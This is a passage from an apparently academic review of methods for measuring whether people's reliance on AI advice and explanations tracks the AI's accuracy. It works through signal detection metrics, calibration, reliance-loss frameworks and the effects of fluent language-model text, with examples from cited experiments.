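Experiments with real money show how far ratings and behaviour can diverge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also as more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donation decisions did not vary between the groups. The advice may still have affected individuals, because group averages can hide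 these effects if some advisers argue for giving more and others for giving less. But a researcher with only the ratings would have predicted that the chatbots influenced decisions more than the human advisers did, and the donations showed no sign of this.

*AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) reports three experiments, with 1,176 participants, that offered investment recommendations from either ChatGPT or a financial professional. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them, but most chose the professional when they were free to choose an adviser.

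Musso and Kappes (2023) asked people which kind of adviser they preferred, then gave them either AI or human advice in an investment game with real payoffs. In the first experiment 138 people played 32 rounds, and in the second 578 people played 26. *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* reports that participants made similar use of AI and human advice overall, whatever their reservations about AI advisers, but that those with strong preferences made better use of the source they favoured.

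These results don't establish a general rule about whether people follow AI or human advice more. Greubel and colleagues, for example, found human advisers significantly less effective than a bank's chatbot at steering people towards a fund, and disclosing the chatbot's interest in the outcome did not reduce its influence. The studies differed in their tasks, advisers and quality of advice.

### Letting people answer "I don't know"

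The responses a study allows also affect how much reliance it finds. If participants must accept or reject every output, those who can't judge one have to guess, and their guesses are counted as reliance or scepticism.

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer, and some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the model was almost always wrong. About 10% of requests to the model failed in the first experiment, and the later experiments used stored wrong answers instead.

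Without AI, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second. With AI available, these figures fell to 6% and 3%. The next three experiments added payment for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

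| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The remaining answers were wrong. In experiment 3, among unpaid participants, wrong answers rose from 40% without AI to 87% with it. Of that 47-point rise, 30 points correspond to fewer people saying "I don't know" and 17 to fewer correct answers. If the researchers had forced everyone to answer, they would have seen more wrong answers with AI but missed most of the reason, which is that the AI gave an answer to people who would otherwise have said "I don't know".

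Participants were also much more confident with AI. In Experiment 2, unpaid participants' average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Salvador describes a drop in confidence instead, possibly because people in that experiment already had a judgement for the advice to contradict, whereas people would have had no answer of their own to many of the film questions.

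Payment helped only a little. In experiment 3, it reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. In experiment 4, where participants could not avoid the advice, payment doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some participants must have overridden the advice they saw. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" less when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

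The payment rule also makes it possible to measure the cost of reliance in money. In experiment 3, paid participants without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, losing an average of about 3 cents over six questions. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong and lost about 36 cents, when they could have lost nothing by declining every question.

Asking participants to rate their confidence may make them less likely to answer "I don't know". Among unpaid participants without AI, 17% of answers were "I don't know" in experiment 2 and 32% in experiment 3. For these participants, the main difference in procedure was that experiment 2 asked for a confidence rating after each question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating had encouraged people to guess, and dropped it. The comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments recruited different people. A study that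 needs both measures could ask only a random half of its participants for ratings.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank responses and random typing as declining, but a hesitant "green?" as an answer. This rule doesn't distinguish participants who leave a box empty because they are bored from those who do so because they realize they don't know the answer.

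The experiments cannot show whether reliance tracks accuracy, because there was almost no correct advice to rely on. With correct advice, a similar fall in "I don't know" answers would mostly have been an improvement. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered the film questions correctly, except the hardest one, which asked what vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The researchers also told Step 3.5 Flash to answer briefly, so the results mainly concern the effect of having an answer available, with little explanation.

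A study that mixes correct and incorrect outputs can let participants say that they cannot tell whether an output is correct, or that they would check before deciding. These responses need their own category in the results. If a participant sees 30 incorrect outputs, accepts 12, rejects 8 and is undecided about 10, she has accepted 40% of all the incorrect outputs but 60% of those she decided on. Reporting only the second figure makes her look more credulous than she was, and counting her undecided cases as rejections credits her with ten errors she never claimed to have found.

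## Calculating whether reliance tracks accuracy

Once researchers know which outputs were correct and which ones a person accepted, they can sort her decisions into four groups. Take the earlier example of a person who saw 100 answers:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output correct | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Output incorrect | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Each row gives an acceptance rate, which is 0.90 for correct outputs (H, for "hit") and 0.20 for incorrect ones (F, for "false alarm"). Both terms come from signal detection theory. False trust is calculated from the first column. Of the 69 outputs she accepted, 6 were wrong, so her false trust is 9%.

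The same arithmetic works for explanations if researchers have labelled them separately from the answers. For example, they can look only at correct answers and compare how often people accept explanations with no errors (H) with how often people accept explanations containing a false fact (F).

Researchers do not agree on which metrics to report. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, sorted them into three competing views of what the term means, and called for a consensus on metrics. A claim that a design "improved appropriate reliance" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to measure it.

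### Discrimination and readiness to accept

H and F both rise when a person becomes more willing to accept outputs in general. Signal detection theory separates this response bias (c) from discrimination (d′):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z (NORM.S.INV in a spreadsheet) converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

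These formulas assume that each output gives the reader a stronger or weaker impression of being right. Correct outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some incorrect outputs seem more convincing than some correct ones. The reader accepts every output whose impression exceeds some threshold. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impressions given by correct and incorrect outputs, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is how far the reader's threshold lies from the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also applies these formulas to language models' own decisions about when to act.

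For the person in the table, d′ is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and c is −0.22, which indicates a slight lean towards accepting answers. If she had accepted 27 of the 30 incorrect answers instead of 6, her d′ would be 0 and her c would be −1.28.

Subtracting F from H is simpler than calculating d′, but the result depends on bias as well as discrimination. A reader with H = 0.60 and F = 0.40 and a much more trusting reader with H = 0.95 and F = 0.87 both have a d′ of about 0.5. Their values of H − F are 0.20 and 0.08, which makes the more trusting reader look much worse at discriminating.

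That comparison assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect outputs vary equally, but often they do not. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, and found unequal variation in all 42 conditions. In human recognition memory, the ratio of the two standard deviations is typically about 0.8. If the same ratio applied to explanations, a reader with an F of 0.5 and a d′ of 0.50 could lower her threshold until F reached 0.9, and her d′ would fall to 0.24 with no change in ability. Comparisons of d′ are therefore safest between groups with similar values of F.

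In a short study, someone may reject every incorrect output, which makes F 0 and z(F) infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. Someone who judges four correct and four incorrect outputs perfectly then gets rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a d′ of 2.56. With 40 of each, a perfect judge gets 4.50. Corrected scores for individuals are therefore comparable only when everyone judged the same number of outputs.

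### Measures that take account of the first answer

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures for studies that collect answers before and after the advice. The measures count only cases in which either the person or the AI was right at first and the other was wrong:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

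relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose a participant's first answer is wrong on 60 questions where the AI then gives the right answer, and she corrects 42 of them. Her relative AI reliance is 0.70. Her first answer is right on another 20 questions where the AI contradicts her, and she keeps 9 of those answers, so her relative self-reliance is 0.45.

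The advice helped her, since she gained 42 right answers and lost 11. But she would have done better by accepting all of it, because she got 51 of these 80 questions right and the AI got 60. According to Schemmer and colleagues, a person beats the AI only if the right answers they keep against wrong advice outnumber the right suggestions they turn down. She kept 9 right answers against wrong advice and turned down 18 right suggestions.

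Either measure alone can mislead, because a person who never changes her mind has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1 but a relative AI reliance of 0. In a less extreme case, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3% to 32.9% compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Reporting only the first result would have made examples look like an improvement with no downside.

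The pair also converts into d′, with relative AI reliance as H and one minus relative self-reliance as F. This conversion changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, in which 200 people judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was wrong half the time. Half the participants also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced the AI.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | d′ |
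|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% | 0.04 |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% | 0.23 |

People given only the advice switched to it in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI advised. This undercuts Schemmer and colleagues' reading of the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance with borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance could easily be chance (p = 0.54). Both groups were poor at telling right advice from wrong, which is unsurprising because people judge these reviews only slightly better than chance.

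These measures suit questions with two possible answers. On a question with four options, a person and the AI can give different wrong answers, and neither measure counts what the person does next. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) uses both measures for hotel reviews with short explanations written by ChatGPT, so the method extends to generated text as long as participants give their own answer first.

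### Five kinds of explanation compared

Palod and colleagues recorded enough data to calculate both acceptance rates, although they did not collect first answers for most questions. They recruited high-school graduates through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. They wanted people who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the entrance-exam problems themselves.

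Each participant saw one of five formats, with 25 people per format. One group saw only the AI's answer. The other groups saw the answer with either the reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. Everyone judged eight problems, and the AI's answer was wrong on half of them. Four of the problems were the same for all participants, and the other four were drawn at random from the full set.

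For each problem, participants first reported whether they knew the answer, might work it out with more time, or could not solve it. Only those who said they knew the answer gave one. Participants then saw the AI's answer, judged whether it was correct, and rated their confidence and trust. They earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

Palod and colleagues report the acceptance rates and false trust in the table below. The values of d′ and c follow from the acceptance rates.

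| Format | Correct answers accepted (H) | Incorrect answers accepted (F) | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

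Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. The table does not support this, because d′ is higher with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, and it is highest with traces.

All of these differences are uncertain. If every judgement were independent, each d′ would have a standard error of about 0.18, and the gap of 0.38 between two-sided explanations and the answer alone would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.88. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and everyone saw the same four problems. Small inconsistencies between the paper's tables also shift some acceptance rates by about a percentage point, which can change a d′ by up to about 0.07.

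Two-sided explanations and trace summaries both made people accept more correct answers and reject more incorrect ones, though Palod and colleagues argue that only two-sided explanations did so. The effects of trace summaries were smaller. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of incorrect answers practically unchanged.

Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but in their results false trust was highest with no explanation. They attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subject. However, they assigned participants to the formats at random, so the other groups' knowledge should have been equally limited.

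Their description of one-sided explanations and traces as persuasive has better support. Both have a clearly more negative c than the answer alone, meaning that people accepted more in general, but even these shifts are less than two standard errors.

Participants' sense of understanding was unreliable. In 83% of cases, they reported that a one-sided explanation helped them see how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model had written the explanation afterwards. The figure for traces was 57%. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged a smaller share of answers correctly when they found it helpful (56% versus 67%).

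The best format also varied with how much people thought they knew. Among participants who might have solved a problem with more time, 64.0% of judgements were right with two-sided explanations and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who could not solve it, traces did slightly better than two-sided explanations (58.9% against 56.7%). Those who claimed to know the answer did best with no explanation (80.0%) and worst with a two-sided one (61.5%). These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so their figures are even less certain.

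### The effect of the system's accuracy

False trust depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how people respond to it. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, then:

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The people who read traces had an H of 0.75 and an F of 0.54. With an AI that is right half the time, this gives a false trust of 42%. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, false trust would be 15%. At 95% it would be under 4%. False trust would fall because the AI made fewer errors, even though the readers were no better at spotting them.

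Comparing false trust between studies with different error rates can make less careful readers look better than more careful ones. If half the outputs are wrong, a careful reader who accepts 90% of correct outputs and 20% of incorrect ones has a false trust of 18%. If only one output in twenty is wrong, someone who accepts everything has a false trust of 5%.

The share of right judgements has the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for one form of advice and 3.8 for another. But these gains came without evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, since the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between the two. In one of the comparisons, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations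 and 37.7% with them.

A person's best threshold also depends on the AI's accuracy, and on what mistakes cost:

best c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of accepting a wrong output / cost of rejecting a right one] / d′

If an AI is right 90% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the best c for someone with a d′ of 2 is −1.10, a strong lean towards accepting. For someone with a d′ of 0.5 it is −4.4, which in practice means accepting everything, because that person's doubts are too unreliable to outweigh the AI's record. If accepting a wrong output were nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one, the best c would be 0 for both people. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore treats overreliance as a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes, not simply as a high acceptance rate.

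H, F and d′ do not contain p, so they are easier to compare between studies. They can still change when a system improves, because people may accept more explanations once they learn that the system is usually right, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Using confidence ratings

A person's rating of how likely an output is to be correct, from 0% to 100%, gives researchers more information than a decision to accept or reject it. Suppose a person uses only three different ratings for 100 outputs, 70 of which are correct.

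| Her confidence that the output is correct | Correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 70% | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 50% | 12 | 8 | 60% |

A calibration curve plots the share correct against confidence. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. This person's points lie below the diagonal at 90% and 70%, where she is overconfident, and above it at 50%, where she is underconfident.

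Expected calibration error is the average distance from the line, with each point weighted by its number of outputs:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_k / N) × |confidence_k − share correct_k|

Here n_k is the number of outputs in group k and N is the total. All three gaps are 10 percentage points, so the error is 0.10. Small groups inflate this figure. A person who is perfectly calibrated in the long run would still show an average gap of about 0.11 by chance after rating ten outputs at 70%.

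Calibration error does not measure discrimination, as Cacioli emphasises for models' confidence in their own outputs. If the person in the table had rated every output at 70%, her calibration error would be 0, even though her ratings would not distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a person's ratings separate correct outputs from incorrect ones, which calibration error misses. The curve plots H against F as the threshold for acceptance moves from the highest rating to the lowest. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The person in the table scores 0.62, and someone who rates everything at 70% scores 0.5. Steyvers and colleagues have used both calibration error and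 AUC to compare people's confidence in language models with the models' own confidence.

Under the same assumptions as d′, AUC is the proportion of the standard normal curve below d′/√2. In the results from Palod and colleagues, the d′ of 0.16 for the answer alone corresponds to an AUC of about 0.54, and the d′ of 0.57 for traces corresponds to about 0.66. If readers of traces saw a right and a wrong answer side by side, they could be expected to pick the right one about two times in three.

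Users must rate how likely the AI's output is to be correct, so someone who is 90% sure that an answer is wrong should give it a 10% chance. Palod and colleagues instead asked people how confident they were in their own judgements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers cannot calculate a calibration error from these ratings because they are not probabilities, but they could still calculate an AUC by ranking responses from a confident "no" to a confident "yes", with "cannot tell" in the middle.

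### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) calculate how much a person loses by following an AI too often or too rarely, and how much she loses by following it in the wrong cases. They define her reliance level as the share of her disagreements with the AI in which she adopts its answer. They compare her score with the scores of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are each to be right, given the information available in each case.

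Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. Half the questions are about arithmetic, and the AI is right on 90% of those. The other half are about case law, and the AI is right on 30% of those.

| Decision-maker | Follows AI on arithmetic | Follows AI on case law | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI (R₀) | 50 | 50 | 60 |
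| Ideal (R) | 50 | 0 | 80 |
| Ideal, but must follow the AI 70 times (Rₘ) | 50 | 20 | 72 |
| The person (B) | 40 | 30 | 60 |

R₀ is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following oneself. The difference between R and R₀ is the most that choosing case by case could add, here 20 right answers. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall by this amount:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

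discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

The reliance loss is 8/20, or 0.4, because she followed the AI 70 times when 50 would have been best. The discrimination loss is 12/20, or 0.6, because she followed it on 30 legal questions while rejecting it on 10 arithmetic ones. The two losses add up to 1, so she gained nothing overall by choosing when to follow the AI.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from following the AI in the wrong cases,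 and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either source.

In a second dataset, from Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained little from their judgements, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and AI outperforming the AI alone. Both losses are divided by the difference between R and R₀, which makes them unstable when that difference is small.

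The third dataset came from a study by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. People who predicted before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have affected how often people followed the AI more than how well they chose when to follow it.

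The method is harder to apply to written explanations. Estimating R requires knowing how often the AI is right in similar cases, but every question and explanation may be unique. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by treating each observed outcome as if the ideal decision-maker could have predicted it, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases. They also assume that an ideal decision-maker could work out everything in an explanation from the case and the AI's advice. This assumption is doubtful for language models, which often add outside facts, such as the populations of Brazil and South America.

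### Predicting the accuracy of a person with an AI

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, connect acceptance rates to the accuracy of the final decisions:

team accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − F) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × H

Here p_H is the person's accuracy without advice and p_AI is the AI's accuracy. H and F cover only cases where the person and the AI disagree, as in the measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The first term is the share of cases where both are initially right, the second is the share where the person is initially right and resists wrong advice, and the third is the share where the person is initially wrong and adopts right advice. The formula assumes that there are two possible answers, that the person and the AI make errors independently, and that people never change an answer the AI agrees with.

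Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When the AI disagreed and was right, people adopted its answer in only 34% of cases. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own right answer in 80% of cases. Much of that 80% reflects a general reluctance to change answers rather than good judgement. With an H of 0.34 and an F of 0.20, d′ is about 0.43 and c is about 0.63, which shows a clear bias towards rejecting the AI's answer.

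Suppose people with these rates are right 70% of the time alone and the AI is right 80% of the time. The formula gives 0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082, or about 75%. The advice helps them, but they still do worse than the AI. With the same d′ and the best threshold, they would reach 80.4%, barely above the AI's accuracy. Becoming more willing to accept advice would recover most of the loss, but only better discrimination could make them much more accurate than the AI.

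For comparison, Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right, about twice the rate at which people adopted correct advice, but rejected its answer in only 47% of the cases where it was wrong. The procedure was still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time.

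These results come mostly from systems other than language models, so the 34% and 80% should not be used as forecasts for chatbots. The datasets include skin images, colonoscopy videos, deepfakes and rearrest predictions. Only one involved a language model, ChatGPT 3.5, which checked news headlines and judged 52% of them correctly. Different people judged those headlines with and without its help, so Berger and colleagues had to use differences between the groups to infer how often people changed their minds.

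### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people accept correct and incorrect outputs? | H and F | Both rise with general readiness to accept |
| How many of the outputs people accept are wrong? | False trust | Depends heavily on the AI's accuracy |
| Can people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones? | d′, or AUC with confidence ratings | d′ assumes equally variable impressions; AUC needs ratings |
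| Do people lean towards accepting or rejecting? | c | The best value depends on the AI's accuracy, the costs of mistakes and d′ |
| Does right advice correct people, and do they resist wrong advice? | Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Needs a first answer; misleading unless read as a pair |
| Does people's confidence match how often outputs are right? | Calibration curve and expected calibration error | The error can be zero without any discrimination |
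| Do people lose more by relying too much or too little, or by relying in the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Needs an estimate of ideal performance |
| Will a person with an AI do better than either alone? | Team accuracy | The formula assumes two options and independent errors |

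## How fluent text breaks the assumptions behind the measures

A person's d′ depends on the explanations she reads as well as on how well she judges them. If a wrong explanation gives her exactly the same impression as a right one, her d′ will be zero however careful she is. Researchers who studied alarms, autopilots and plant controls could usually make four assumptions that kept this problem small:

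- A failing system shows signs of failing.
- Users learn how reliable a system is from seeing it succeed and fail.
- A better-looking explanation is more likely to be right.
- People's ratings of an explanation reflect its content.

With language models, each of these holds only under certain conditions.

### Errors without symptoms

Machines often give some warning when they fail, such as a stuck gauge, a hot motor or two sensors that disagree. People can overlook these signs, as the crew of the *Royal Majesty* did when the satellite receiver's small display showed that it had lost its signal and was only estimating the ship's position. A language model's errors often come with no warning. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that models present made-up content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

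Whether a reader can detect an error depends on what they can compare it with. The wrong answer about Brazil's population conflicted with the figures in its explanation, and faulty code may crash. But nothing in the explanation about fingerprints conflicts with its answer, so a reader needs outside knowledge to have a good reason to reject it. The assumption still holds for errors that conflict with the text itself or with something the reader already knows or can easily test. Researchers can label each wrong item by where the evidence against it is. People with a d′ near zero on errors that nobody could find in the text may still have read it carefully.

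A model could provide the missing sign by sounding less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. People respond strongly to such wording. *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments built around a trivia game, with 50 participants in each. Players saw a question and the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", but never the answer. They could rely on the agent, which won or lost them points, or say they would look the answer up later, which scored nothing. In one experiment, they relied on the agent after 95.2% of confident openings and 9.6% of tentative ones.

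Context changed the effect of the same words. Players relied on moderately confident phrases such as "I'm pretty sure it's" about five percentage points more often when the agent's other replies were tentative than when they were confident. They relied on moderate phrases for 58.5% of college mathematics questions but 49.6% of law questions. Greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by only 1.68 points on average. Zhou and colleagues also mention a 30% difference in reliance between players who formed different opinions of the agent's competence, which does not show that a greeting could raise reliance that much.

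Players never saw an answer, so the experiments isolate the effects of wording and context but cannot show whether reliance tracked accuracy. Hedging helps readers find errors only if the model hedges more often when it is wrong. Researchers can check this in their own materials by comparing how often confident and tentative outputs are correct.

### Learning from successes and failures

Suppose a model gives someone 100 answers and ten are wrong. If she finds out about only two of the errors, she will put the model's accuracy at 98% instead of 90%, and further use will make her more confident in that wrong figure. She probably learns even less about the answers she rejects, since people have little reason to check whether advice they ignored was right.

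People can learn quickly from feedback, even about how far to trust fluent text. *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Unkelbach, 2010) describes a 2007 experiment in which Unkelbach first showed participants obviously true or false statements, such as that a day has 24 hours or that aluminium is heavier than gold. For one group, the colours made the true statements easy to read and the false ones hard to read, and for another group this was reversed. When both groups then judged unfamiliar statements, the first was more likely to believe those that were easy to read, and the second those that were hard to read. What participants had learned also affected their judgments when Unkelbach made the new statements easier to process by repeating them instead of changing their colour.

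The assumption therefore holds where feedback is quick and covers most outputs, as when a programmer runs a model's code against thorough tests. It fails for health or geography questions when nobody checks the answers. In a long conversation, there may be no single decision for feedback to correct. Even good feedback can go out of date when a developer updates the model, because the model's accuracy can change while its prose reads the same.

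An experiment that reveals the right answer after every question can misrepresent ordinary use, because chatbot users rarely have that information. Without any feedback, the results mostly reflect the expectations participants brought with them. When there is feedback, comparing early questions with late ones shows whether participants learned from it.

### Fluency as evidence of truth

Judging a text partly by how well it reads is often sensible, because people who know a subject can usually explain it more clearly than people who are bluffing. Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler form of fluency, which is how easily someone takes in a single statement.

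In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz asked 229 students whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Half the statements were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some appeared in blue or red, which stood out clearly from the white background, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stood out less. Students judged the more visible statements true more often, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

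Later evidence on colour is mixed. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to replicate a related finding, that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after a run of harder ones. In their two online studies, neither colour contrast nor surprise affected judgements of truth, although people read the high-contrast statements faster. They combined their results with published studies and concluded that the effect of colour may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

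Repetition also makes statements easier to process, and its effect on how true they seem is better established. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found that repeated statements seemed truer by 0.37 standard deviations.

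Studies of colour and repetition give only indirect evidence about polished prose. Studies of rhyme are a little more direct, because rhyme depends on wording. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people thought "Birds of a feather flock together" was truer than the same saying with "conjointly" in place of "together".

Reber and Unkelbach argue that fluency is a reliable guide to truth if most of the statements a person has encountered are true. Repetition makes statements easier to process, so most of the statements the person finds easy to process will then be true as well. They call a guide reliable if using it leads to correct decisions significantly more than 50% of the time.

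That standard is too low for deciding whether reliance tracks accuracy, because someone who believes everything from a fluent and usually accurate model would meet it with a d′ of zero. Fluency can help people tell right from wrong only if the model's right explanations tend to read better than its wrong ones:

share of fluent explanations that are right = pR / [pR + (1 − p)W]

Suppose a group of students gives explanations that are right half the time, and 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones are fluent. Then 67% of the fluent explanations are right, so fluency is useful evidence of accuracy. Now suppose a language model is also right half the time, but 95% of its explanations are fluent whether they are right or wrong. A fluent explanation from the model is right 50% of the time, the same as any other.

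The assumption holds where a model writes noticeably worse on questions it cannot answer reliably. This may be true of some models and subjects, and researchers can test it by asking people who do not know the answers to rate how well each explanation reads.

### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how much a reader could lose when fluency stops being informative. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

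A user gets some evidence about whether each output is right, perhaps by checking a step against what she knows. This evidence averages 0.5 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. She also notices how fluent the output is, adds the two, and accepts the output if the total exceeds 0.9.

At first, fluency averages 0.8 for right outputs and 0 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The totals average 1.3 and 0. If evidence and fluency vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12, and d′ is 1.3 / 1.12 = 1.16. Once a language model writes the outputs, they all have a fluency of 1. The totals now average 1.5 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 0.50.

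| | Right outputs more fluent | All outputs equally fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (H) | 64% | 73% |
| Wrong outputs accepted (F) | 21% | 54% |
| d′ | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.22 | −0.35 |
| Right judgements, 50% system | 71% | 59% |
| Right judgements, 90% system | 65% | 70% |

When the system is right 90% of the time, a larger share of the user's judgements are correct even though her d′ falls by more than half.

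She could respond by becoming more sceptical. If she raised her threshold from 0.9 to 1.8, her d′ would still be 0.50. She would again accept only 21% of wrong outputs, but also only 38% of right ones.

The model leaves out the fact that clear wording can make errors easier to check. A reader will find a false latitude more quickly in a short, plain sentence than in a tangled one. If clearer wording exposes enough errors to lower the average evidence for wrong outputs from 0 to −0.66, the user's d′ returns to 1.16 and she accepts 29% of wrong outputs. But to make up for the lost signal, the wording has to more than double the gap in evidence between right and wrong outputs, from 0.5 to 1.16. Short sentences and defined terms might do this because they show readers exactly what the text claims, whereas an assured tone gives them nothing extra to check.

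The user in the illustration also keeps giving fluency the same weight. Real users may stop being impressed by it once they learn that chatbots nearly always write well. Someone who ignored fluency from the start would have a d′ of 0.50 both before and after the language model took over.

### Ratings and the feeling of understanding

In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some were sound, while others only restated the finding. Half of the explanations included neuroscience irrelevant to the argument. Novices and students on a neuroscience course found explanations more satisfying with the irrelevant neuroscience, especially when the explanation was bad, but experts did not.

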